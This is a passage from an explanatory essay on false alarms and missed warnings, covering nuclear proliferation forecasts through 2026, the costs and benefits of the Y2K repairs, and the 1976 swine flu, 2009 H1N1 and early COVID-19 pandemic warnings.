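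The fear of nuclear spread influenced policy. After China's test in 1964, President Johnson asked a group of senior advisers, the Gilpatric committee, what to do about the spread of nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center, summarising work by Francis Gavin, describes how their advice helped lead to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promise not to acquire such weapons. It isn't clear how much the forecasts contributed to this and how much the Chinese test itself did. Matthew Fuhrmann, in a discussion of Miller's work published by ISSF, notes that some American officials were already worried about chain reactions of proliferation before 1964.

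Squassoni reports in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021) that most observers give the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the main credit for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Hymans disagrees because weapons projects were already failing in the 1970s and 1980s, when the treaty's inspections were weak. This is a good argument about countries that broke the rules, but it applies much less to countries that never started a project, and the treaty may have had most of its effect on them.

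Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two explanations:

- **Government records.** If the danger was averted, they should show leaders who seriously considered a bomb and dropped the idea because of a treaty, a guarantee or a threat. If the forecasts were wrong, they should mostly show leaders who never wanted one. Yusuf finds that most of the countries on the lists never began a weapons programme, which favours the view that the forecasts were wrong. But Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, argues that sanctions work best as a threat, so a country they deterred might never have begun a programme either.
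- **Comparisons between countries.** If American pressure and protection made the difference, countries that depended on the United States should have held back more often than similar countries that didn't. Egypt's decision counts against this, as do the decisions of Britain and France, which built bombs despite American protection. The cases of Taiwan and Australia count in its favour.
- **The date of the forecast.** The non-proliferation treaty came into force in 1970, so it can't excuse the CIA for naming too many candidates in 1975. The CIA's analysts already knew about it. Later sanctions might excuse them in part.

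The answer may also differ from one forecast to another. McNamara's warning about eight countries looks like a mixture of hits and averted dangers. Four of the eight got the bomb. Of the other four, Miller credits American efforts with stopping Japan and Australia, and American analysts wrote in 1960 that West Germany would hold back as long as it trusted American protection. Only Sweden is hard to count as an averted danger, because it did military nuclear research but had no formal American guarantee.

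Beaton's forecast is much harder to defend in this way. Besides the countries he expected to be nuclear by 1975, he named 24 that might follow by 1995, and only Pakistan and South Africa did. His list included Austria, Finland, Greece and Mexico. Crediting the treaty with stopping these countries would require evidence that they had been heading for a bomb. Kennedy named no countries, so his warning is harder to classify, but the top of his range was probably a false alarm.

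### Can specialists do better?

Good forecasters had to identify the few countries that would build a bomb among the many that could. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested whether specialists were better at this than well-educated people from other fields.

In surveys in 1988 and 1997, participants estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The candidates were nearly all countries with a past or present weapons programme or the ability to start one. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists. By 2022, three candidates had met the definition: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

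| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average 25-year probability for countries that did it | 72% | 52% |
| Average 25-year probability for candidates that didn't | 9% | 13% |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Share of forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 23% (15 of 66) | 45% (37 of 83) |

Both groups showed some skill, since they beat the Brier score of about 0.08 that someone would have had by always answering 0%. Both overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, the specialists by about four percentage points and the others by about six. These errors are far smaller than Beaton's.

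Tetlock and colleagues call the last row a false positive rate, but it is a false alarm ratio. If every forecast above 50% counts as an alarm, the false alarm rate was about 2% for both groups. But when a country went on to test, the specialists had given a probability above 50% in 74% of cases, against 41% for the others (leaving out forecasts of exactly 50%). So the specialists' alarms were more reliable mainly because they foresaw more of the actual tests.

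In 1997, one forecaster reasoned that many countries could build the bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The forecaster worried mainly about South Asia, where India and Pakistan seemed close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and about North Korea, which seemed five to ten years from a bomb. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think the forecaster's view was common among the specialists but not among the others.

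The study is too small to settle much. All the successful forecasts concern three countries, so the hundreds of forecasts provide much less evidence than their number suggests. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which made it easy to predict. Specialists in national borders did no better than other people at forecasting border changes.

Specialists may also be too calm about events that have no precedent. In 1997, nuclear weapons specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had.

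### Iran and East Asia in late 2026

People are again forecasting a proliferation cascade, in which one country's bomb leads its neighbours to build their own. Yusuf describes two versions that were already common in 2009. In the Middle East, an Iranian bomb would lead Saudi Arabia, Turkey and perhaps Syria and Egypt to build bombs too. In East Asia, North Korea's bomb would have the same effect on South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

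The forecast that nuclear weapons would spread through East Asia has had a fair test. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, and 20 years later Japan, South Korea and Taiwan still haven't built one. If the chance that at least one of them would do so had been 10% a year, the probability of none doing so in 20 years would have been only 12%. At 2% a year, it would have been 67%. The record is therefore evidence against a rapid cascade, but it can't rule out a slow one.

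Japan's policy may nevertheless be changing. In July 2026 its defence minister called for a discussion of nuclear weapons policy without taboos. 环球杂志, which accuses the Japanese government of a new militarism, reports that the government wants to weaken its long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country. That would make it easier for the United States to bring its nuclear weapons to Japan, but it would not give Japan its own. Forecasters who treat the change as a step towards a Japanese bomb need separate evidence that Japan intends to build one.

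The predicted cascade in the Middle East depended on Iran building a bomb, and Iran is not among the nine nuclear-armed states. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and began another campaign in early 2026. In September President Trump was still threatening to strike an underground site if Iran refused a deal. If Iran never builds a bomb, supporters of the attacks will say they averted the danger, but if it does, critics will say the attacks provoked it, as Hymans says of the 1981 attack on Iraq.

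Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible." His statement is better evidence of intent than most Cold War forecasters had, but he had a reason to exaggerate, since the threat might persuade other countries to restrain Iran. *How Trump's Saudi deal could spark a nuclear arms race in the Middle East* (Kidwai, 2026) reports that experts now fear a new agreement to supply Saudi Arabia with American civilian nuclear technology could make the region less stable. The agreement could increase Saudi Arabia's ability to build a bomb without changing how much it wants one.

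A cascade might also stop before countries build weapons. Levite and Dalton (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that the nuclear threshold, where a country could build a weapon but has not, is becoming more important. If several countries reached that point and stayed there, predictions of new nuclear powers would be wrong, but warnings of a more dangerous region might be right. Forecasters should say whether they expect new nuclear powers or a more dangerous region.

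Current warnings also use "chain reaction" to mean an arms race among the nine countries that already have the bomb, as SIPRI's researchers do in Walsroder Zeitung's *Forscher warnen vor nuklearem Wettrüsten und Kettenreaktion* (2026). Such a race could be very dangerous even if no tenth country gets the bomb, so the poor record of cascade forecasts is no reason to dismiss these warnings.

That record justifies some doubt about a rapid spread to new countries. Yusuf predicted in 2009 that the nuclear world of 2020 might look much the same, and no new country had acquired nuclear weapons by then. But the past is a weaker guide if the things that held countries back are changing. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and some of America's allies have become less sure of its protection. If Miller is right, actually losing that protection should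 lead some of them to start weapons programmes. Pelopidas's and Hymans's arguments imply that most will still not want a bomb, and that several of those that do will fail to build one.

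## Was the millennium bug a false alarm?

Computers did have a serious date fault, so the millennium bug was not a false alarm in that sense. But some people who call it one may mean that the fault was never likely to make society collapse, and the evidence available by late 1999 supports them. Others may mean that the world spent too much on repairs. Many offices and small firms probably did, but nobody has worked out how much of the total spending was wasted.

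### How two missing digits could stop a program

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1995 became 95. The habit began with punched cards, which had room for only 80 characters. To work out the age of a child born in 1995, a program would subtract 95 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 that gave 4, but in 2000 it gave −95, and a program that ignored the minus sign would make the child 95 years old. Because of this error, payroll software at Berlin's German Opera denied parents a family subsidy. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, gives this example.

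Programs that compared dates also went wrong. Some shop terminals rejected valid bank cards that expired in 00 because they treated 00 as earlier than 99. Engineers were less sure about embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and factory machines. Owners often didn't know whether these systems kept track of the date, and many could be fixed only by replacing the equipment.

Programmers could expand every year to four digits, which meant changing every file and every connected program. Or they could keep two digits and have the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but it only postponed the problem to 2020.

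### From Bemer to public alarm

By the late 1950s, Robert Bemer, who wrote much of the business programming language COBOL, had found a way to record four-digit years. He published warnings about the two-digit year in 1971 and 1979. Taylor (1999) reports in the TIME article *Y2K* that the warnings were mocked. If companies had listened, they could have corrected the dates cheaply as they replaced their systems.

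In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999), a computer security researcher at Cambridge, describes a lost chance to fix the bug early. Anderson was working for a bank in 1986 when his boss noticed that its new accounting software would begin to fail in 1999. The directors had already approved the software and refused to change it, so the boss resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

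The Canadian programmer Peter de Jager finally drew attention to the millennium bug with "Doomsday 2000", a 1993 article in the magazine *Computerworld*. In *You've got to be Kidding!*, de Jager (1997) asked readers to imagine a world with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no deliveries to shops. By January 1999, 59% of Americans in a TIME/CNN poll were at least somewhat concerned, a third said they might stockpile food and water, and 9% thought the world as they knew it would end.

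Officials were calmer. In March 1999, a US Senate committee said that talk of the death of civilization was greatly exaggerated but that serious disruption was possible without more work, according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999). Late that year, President Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* (1999).

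Estimates of worldwide Y2K spending mostly run from $300 billion to $500 billion, a range that Thomas says is not well evidenced. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, takes its $500 billion figure from a *Newsweek* journalist. For the United States alone, it gives estimates from about $100 billion (the Commerce Department) to as much as $225 billion (the consultancy Gartner).

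### What failed

Power, telephones and banks kept working on 1 January 2000. At a meeting later that month, the people who had managed the repairs considered 80% of the failures that did occur insignificant, according to *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001). Another 16% had briefly interrupted a service, and 4% had interrupted one significantly.

Some systems did fail. Eight hundred slot machines shut down at a Delaware racetrack. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film that seemed to be a hundred years overdue. A bank fault caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The Pentagon lost the ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas blames on a botched repair. Accounts of the failures sometimes differ. Thomas lists 15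 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, while the Senate committee reported minor faults at seven nuclear plants, none of them in a safety system. The committee also said it could not verify every incident on its list.

The worst failure in Thomas's account was in a computer system used by nine British hospitals. From January 2000, it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women when estimating their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some who should have had further tests were told they didn't need them. Nobody discovered the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition.

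### How likely was a collapse?

De Jager's prediction of chaos began with the words "Unless they are fixed", so the quiet New Year didn't refute it. To judge it, we need to know what would have happened without any repairs.

The millennium bug probably posed little threat to embedded systems. According to the Senate committee, experts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 test results pointed to 0.001%. If the world had seven billion embedded systems, as a British government report estimated, the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to 70,000. Many of those failures would have been harmless. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with World Bank funding, found that a "failure" in a power or telephone system often meant an incorrect record rather than a loss of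 service.

Financial and business software was much more vulnerable, because it uses dates constantly. The International Y2K Cooperation Center thought many of these systems would have stopped completely without repairs. It had an interest in saying so, but programmers who tested such systems also found many errors. De Jager was probably wrong about the traffic lights, but he may have been right that many companies would have been unable to send bills.

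In July 1998 Anderson told a seminar in Cambridge that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as power cuts lasting more than two days. He gave 15% to lesser disruption and 60% to indirect harm from business failures abroad. That left a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy, which is roughly what happened. These were sensible odds for someone who didn't yet have the test results, and a 5% risk of serious disruption was worth planning for.

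Anderson had bought a secluded country house in 1996, partly in case of unrest, with a wood stove and a well. By December 1999 the well had broken and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to mend it. Thomas had also become fairly confident, because failures had not increased as the date approached. He told Columbia Engineering's oral history of the bug that he still stored dried food and filled his baths with water. These were reasonable precautions against an unlikely disaster, since a bath of water costs almost nothing.

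### The case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in newspaper columns in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he concludes that most of the spending was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixed the others only if they failed, a policy known as "fix on failure".

His main evidence is that countries and organisations that prepared little had little trouble. Italy's official body for the problem didn't meet until February 1999, and a British group advised travellers to avoid the country around New Year, but Italy had no serious failures. Small businesses and schools that had ignored the bug reopened in January with few or no problems.

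Quiggin also argues that the authorities could have known this in time. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their software was already handling the new dates. Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

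That estimate is uncertain. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, so a year without any was compatible with five or six in 2000. Gartner also expected embedded failures to spike when the date changed, and a quiet 1999 was weak evidence about those. Tests on embedded chips supplied the missing evidence only in the last months of the year, when most of the money had been spent. Quiggin's argument is therefore stronger against the spending in late 1999 than against the spending in 1998.

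The best evidence that the millennium bug was a false alarm comes from Anderson, who published it three weeks before the date change. Cambridge University had asked more than a hundred departments, institutes and colleges to check their equipment, which ranged from office computers to particle accelerators. None of the faults they found would have seriously disrupted the university if staff had ignored them until January. If an electronic door system failed, for instance, someone could fit a metal lock in half an hour. Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted, and that the typical small business owner who was doing nothing was acting rationally.

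### The case for the repairs

Thomas replies with a long list of faults that engineers caught in time. When a Swedish utility set the clocks in a reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at an assembly plant in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP's exploration business told its consultants that finding one error on its oil platforms had justified the cost of its whole programme.

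Some of these faults would have done less harm than it might seem. Quiggin points out that engineers design critical equipment to fail safely, as a reactor does when it shuts down. But a country could still run short of electricity if several reactors shut down on the same winter night. Ordinary bugs appear at different times, so somebody is usually free to fix them, but the millennium bug could have struck thousands of organisations at once, all needing the same few programmers. Quiggin replies, however, that date errors in accounting and payroll programs would have been spread over many months, because these programs use both past and future dates.

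Fix on failure also works only if somebody notices the failure. When a till stops working, the shop finds out within minutes. The hospital system that miscalculated women's ages kept producing results that looked normal, and by the time anyone noticed, it was too late to undo the harm. Quiggin's policy therefore needs an exception for programs that can keep running while giving wrong results, as well as for those that must never stop.

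### Prepared and unprepared countries

The millennium bug threatened every country on the same day, but some countries had prepared far more than others. This makes it a natural experiment, in which circumstances create the groups that a researcher would otherwise have to set up. If the prepared and unprepared countries had equally little trouble, the preparations might seem to have achieved nothing.

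The main difficulty is that countries used the same software. A supplier that wrote a patch (a small correction to a program) could send it to customers everywhere. According to The Conversation, this protected people who made no preparations. Suppose a country starts with 100 serious faults, suppliers' patches remove 90 of them, and local work removes nine of the remaining ten.

| What people do | Failures in January 2000 |
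|---|---|
| Suppliers send patches and the country also checks its own systems | 1 |
| Suppliers send patches and the country does nothing else | 10 |
| Nobody anywhere repairs anything | 100 |

Comparing the two kinds of country shows only the difference between one failure and ten. A government can use the comparison to judge whether its own checks were worth paying for when everyone else was already making repairs, but not to work out what would have happened if nobody had made any. Anderson's survey has the same limit, because suppliers had already provided patches for all of Cambridge's major equipment that needed them.

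Late starters gained in other ways too. Repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but automated tools later cut this to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. Early starters had also published which devices were vulnerable, so others could skip checking the rest. Umpleby reports that when Italy's coordinator finally contacted the main utilities, they told him the problem had been fixed. Multinational companies had apparently been working with the utilities for some time without informing the government.

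Quiggin doubts that late starters could have borrowed so much, since the official story was that people had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and do the same if borrowing did work. Waiting might have been a good plan for a single country, but it could not have worked for everyone, because somebody had to write the tools and pay for the first tests.

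Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. Estimates of spending in 1999, quoted by Thomas, allow a rough comparison using telephone lines as a stand-in for the number of computer systems:

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Spending per telephone line |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | $38 |

Italy was spending half as much per line of code as the United States. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because the research firm behind these figures estimated total American spending at $134 billion. Even so, Italy is better described as starting late than as doing nothing.

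Lower dependence on computers is another possible explanation. It is a good one for poor countries but a weaker one for Italy, where computers were widespread. Quiggin adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, because two-digit years were most common in old software.

Finally, we don't know how many failures the unprepared countries had. The Senate committee noted that companies and governments had no reason to report problems they could quietly fix. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some there. According to the committee's list, more than 15% of small businesses in France had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems. If that is right, many small firms had failures and coped with them, which supports Quiggin's policy but not the idea that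 the bug was imaginary.

Better records could have settled much of this. Engineers could see what the bug would do to an unrepaired system by setting its clock forward, a kind of test that isn't possible for a pandemic or a war. Companies ran many such tests, and a representative sample of the results, with the likely cost of each fault, would show how much danger the repairs removed. Researchers could also have tested whether local checking was worthwhile by comparing schools or small firms that used the same patched software, some of which had checked everything and some nothing. They would have needed error logs for the first months of 2000 and invoices that separated repairs from upgrades the owners had planned anyway. In *Y2K*, Quiggin looks back after 25 years and finds almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits. He says hardly anyone has changed their mind.

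### Which repairs were worth the money?

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed repair, and Thomas agrees that suppliers sold unnecessary upgrades and that people exaggerated the threat. They disagree about how many systems were worth checking.

The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers, of which only 83 used dates and about three had a fault. Suppose each test cost $1,000. Testing all 832 would then have been worthwhile only if each fault, left alone, would have cost Kraft more than about $280,000. A fault could have cost that much, because Kraft would have had to destroy any food that might be undercooked. If Kraft had known in advance which 83 controllers used dates, the figure would have been about $28,000. An office that tested its fax machines was unlikely to prevent a loss of even $28,000.

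The total cost was also smaller than it sounds. Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost less than 1% of an organisation's operating revenue. Some of that money paid for computers that companies would have bought later anyway, and many organisations got their first complete list of the systems they owned. These benefits offset some of the waste, but they don't justify checking equipment that had no clock.

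### Who had reason to exaggerate?

Consultants earned large fees from the bug, and some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would replace it. But Quiggin rejects the theory that consultants invented the scare. He thinks they amplified an existing worry, and that fear of blame did more than greed to keep spending high. An official who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit for saving money but might be blamed for any breakdown, while one who recommended checking everything was safe, because he could say the checks had worked if nothing happened.

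Lawyers and auditors added to the pressure. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof that the clients' critical systems would work. American companies also feared that juries would punish them for ignoring a known risk. In July 1999 Congress passed a law to discourage frivolous lawsuits over the bug, but most preparations were under way by then. Suppliers feared lawsuits too, and Anderson complains that their letters of reassurance seemed to have been written by lawyers to avoid promising anything.

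Quiggin thinks that only English-speaking countries mounted a large response, and that the threat of lawsuits helps to explain why. The spending figures don't fit the first claim well. Sweden ranked first for spending among the 50 countries in the International Y2K Cooperation Center's index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems. Some analysts also thought that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States.

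Although people who sold repairs had reason to overstate the danger before the date, people whose systems failed had reason to hide the failures afterwards. De Jager told Columbia Engineering, for example, that a bank might start a run on its deposits if it admitted it couldn't move money between accounts.

### Did it damage later trust?

Thomas says that people now cite the millennium bug as a reason to ignore expert warnings, such as those about climate change. The Conversation says that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists cite it this way. Neither gives figures, and people who already distrust experts may just be using the bug as a convenient example.

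Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode made people less willing to believe later warnings. A survey could have asked the same people before and after January 2000 how much they trusted computer experts. The TIME/CNN questions that Taylor printed covered what people feared and what they planned to do about it, but not whom they believed.

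## What do pandemic warnings show about both errors?

In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. In early 2020 many officials and journalists played down the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2009 influenza pandemic is harder to classify, because the virus spread worldwide but killed far fewer people than many had feared.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

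In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began getting respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught swine flu, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an account that the next health secretary commissioned. Blood tests later suggested that as many as 500 recruits had been infected, so the virus was passing from person to person.

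Experts had several reasons to expect a pandemic. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to the new virus. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading specialists assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. One of them, Edwin Kilbourne, thought pandemics came every 11 years, which made the next one due in 1979. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that these theories rested on only two or three well-documented pandemics. Investigators also looked for human cases outside Fort Dix and found none that they couldn't trace to pigs, which was evidence against a pandemic.

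On 10 March 1976, CDC's outside advisers met to decide what to recommend about swine flu. The decision to make a vaccine couldn't wait, because manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). David Sencer was CDC's director in 1976, and both men helped to run the programme. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures at the meeting. As the warning moved up through the government, officials stated it with much more confidence.

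| Date | Source | How likely was a pandemic? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most of CDC's advisers, privately | 2% to 20% |
| 13 March | Sencer's memo | A "strong possibility" |
| 15 March | Health secretary David Mathews, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |
| 24 March | President Ford, in public | A "very real possibility" |

Mathews had asked for the probability, and an official had answered "unknown". Mathews reasoned that no politician could tell voters after a disaster that a risk of 2% or 5% had seemed too small to spend money on. His note also treated any pandemic as a repeat of 1918. An adviser who gave a pandemic a 2% chance, and gave any pandemic a 2% chance of being as deadly as 1918, would put the chance of another 1918 at only 0.04%. Sencer and Millar blame a member of the secretary's staff for raising fears of another 1918, which they say CDC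 had played down. But Sencer's own memo gave the 1918 death toll in its opening list of facts.

On 24 March Ford asked a group of scientists whether anyone objected to a national vaccination programme, and nobody spoke. He then asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for every American. One of the scientists later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real.

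At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of using it. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, didn't pursue the question. His staff had rejected stockpiling the day before, because a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity and flu could spread through a whole city in that time.

Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine injured people. Ten days later, three people over 70 died soon after vaccination at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended the programme. The deaths were a coincidence. CDC estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die just after being vaccinated. CDC might have reduced the alarm by publishing that figure beforehand.

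In November doctors in Minnesota began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, in people who had received the vaccine. The government halted the programme on 16 December. By then, only one new case of swine flu without a direct link to pigs had appeared, in Missouri. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* estimates that the 1976 vaccine caused about ten extra cases of the syndrome per million vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all. CDC estimated the risk of a fatal case at one in 2 million, which implies about 20 deaths.

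### Was the warning wrong, or the response?

Hansen and Tickner count the 1976 programme as one of their four false alarms. That verdict fits Mathews's note, in which he wrote that the virus would kill a million people, but not the advisers' private odds, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the government should have treated making the vaccine and injecting it as separate decisions. Only manufacture had to begin in the spring. The government could have stored the vaccine and announced in advance what would trigger vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Some sceptics in the states said later that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of such an outbreak.

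Nobody pressed for this, perhaps partly because the advisers saw little harm in an unnecessary programme. Reuel Stallones, one of the most persuasive advisers, explained the decision with a table of four outcomes, like the one for the commuter and the rain. In his table, only a pandemic without a programme harmed public health. He counted a programme without a pandemic as harmless, ignoring side effects and any damage to CDC's reputation.

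The economic case was also stronger for making the vaccine than for giving it to everyone. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion. If a $135 million programme prevented that whole loss, the cost-loss ratio would be about 2%, and a 10% chance of an epidemic would easily justify the programme. But a vaccine protects only people who accept it. Schoenbaum and colleagues found that, at a 10% chance, offering the vaccine to the whole population was not the best policy, and a programme for adults aged 25 and over was justified if more than 59% of them took part. Their paper came out the day before vaccination began. A Gallup poll had already found that only 53% of Americans intended to be vaccinated, and about one in five eventually were.

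Waiting would have been risky too. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) finds that the World Health Organization (WHO) advised other countries to wait and see mostly because they could make little vaccine. It also finds that this advice, which looks wise in hindsight, relied on patchy monitoring of new outbreaks. In 1957 and 1968, pandemics had peaked before any country could vaccinate enough people. A stockpile would have removed the delay in making the vaccine, but distributing it would still have taken time.

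A rough calculation shows how much the choice between vaccinating at once and waiting for a second outbreak depended on the chance of a pandemic. The 1968 pandemic killed about 34,000 Americans, according to *Heading off the next pandemic*, or 170 per million. The calculation assumes that a 1976 pandemic would have been equally deadly, that the vaccine worked perfectly, and that waiting would have halved the number of lives it saved. Vaccinating a million people at once would then have saved 85 more lives than waiting if the pandemic came, but would have caused an average of half a death from Guillain-Barré whether it came or not. Counting only deaths, vaccinating at once was better if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.6%.

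By October that chance had fallen, because months had passed without another outbreak. If there was an 80% chance that a coming pandemic would have appeared by then, an original estimate of 10% should have dropped to about 2%, and an original 2% to about 0.4%. On these figures, a person who started at 10% still had reason to vaccinate, but a person who started at 2% should have waited. Counting the non-fatal paralysis and the loss of trust would strengthen the case for waiting. But the main wave of 1918 didn't arrive until late summer, so the quiet months may have been weaker evidence against a pandemic than I've assumed.

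In October, officials couldn't have known the size of the side effect, but they could have revised the odds of a pandemic if they had had a figure to start from. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote that Ford was stuck as long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. Sencer lost his job over the programme, yet in 2006 he and Millar still argued that overreaction is the better error when lives are at stake. Even they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak is open to serious question.

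### The 2009 pandemic

In April 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. Late that month Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, said that "all of humanity" is under threat during a pandemic. When WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June, laboratories had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries. Chan said she expected the pandemic to be moderately severe, at least at first.

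Most patients recovered quickly, and governments had ordered far more vaccine than people wanted. In June 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Some critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the declaration. Inside Story reports that two Canadian doctors instead blamed rigid planning. They said WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic to no longer require a completely new virus or severe disease, and that a virus then appeared that met only the new definition.

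Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the 1976 account, chaired the official review of WHO's response. The reviewers reported in 2011 that they had found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but they criticised WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently, lacking a good measure of severity, and keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. WHO's formal criteria for a pandemic concerned how far a virus had spread, but a page on its website had said pandemics cause enormous numbers of deaths.

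Later research also raised the estimated death toll. WHO's count of about 18,500 covered only people whose infection a laboratory had confirmed. In 2012 a team led by CDC researchers estimated that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, with a range of 151,700 to 575,400. About 80% of them were under 65, whereas seasonal flu mostly kills older people. Even so, the 1968 pandemic was roughly seven times as deadly relative to the world's population.

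The declaration was therefore correct about the spread of the virus. It was a false alarm only for people who took "pandemic" to mean a disaster like 1918, a reading that WHO's website had encouraged. The warning would have been clearer with separate estimates of spread and severity, which Mathews had conflated in 1976. American officials had studied the lessons of 1976 closely, but *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) still found a mismatch between their messages about the vaccine, the press coverage and what the public believed.

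### The warnings of early 2020

China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January. On 26 January Taleb and two colleagues published a note urging governments to restrict travel at once. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of CDC told Americans to expect the virus to spread in their country and perhaps to disrupt their lives severely. The pandemic was mostly a case of unheeded warnings, and it was not a miss in the strict sense because people did warn about it.

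Many others were reassuring. The news site Vox tweeted that the outbreak would not be a deadly pandemic. The Daily Beast called flu the real threat. At the end of February, Anthony Fauci said that Americans didn't yet need to change their daily habits, but that this could change.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) that the pandemic was hard to predict and that even the superforecasters did badly. On 20 February they gave only a 3% chance that the world would have 200,000 cases a month later, which it did. He thinks the real failure was that people heard "probably not" and did nothing. If experts thought there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands and wreck the economy, he writes, journalists should have put that in the headline.

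Alexander had seen the same difference in a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them. Regular users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for the service, gave it a 12% chance of working. A comparison group with no interest in it gave 15%. The groups held similar beliefs but acted differently. Alexander praises the journalist Kelsey Piper for acting on a small chance in the case of the virus. On 6 February 2020 she wrote that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but still possible, and she later urged readers to buy essential supplies. A forecaster made a similar point to UnHerd, saying that governments should prepare for an outcome worse than 95% of the possibilities, not one worse than only 50%.

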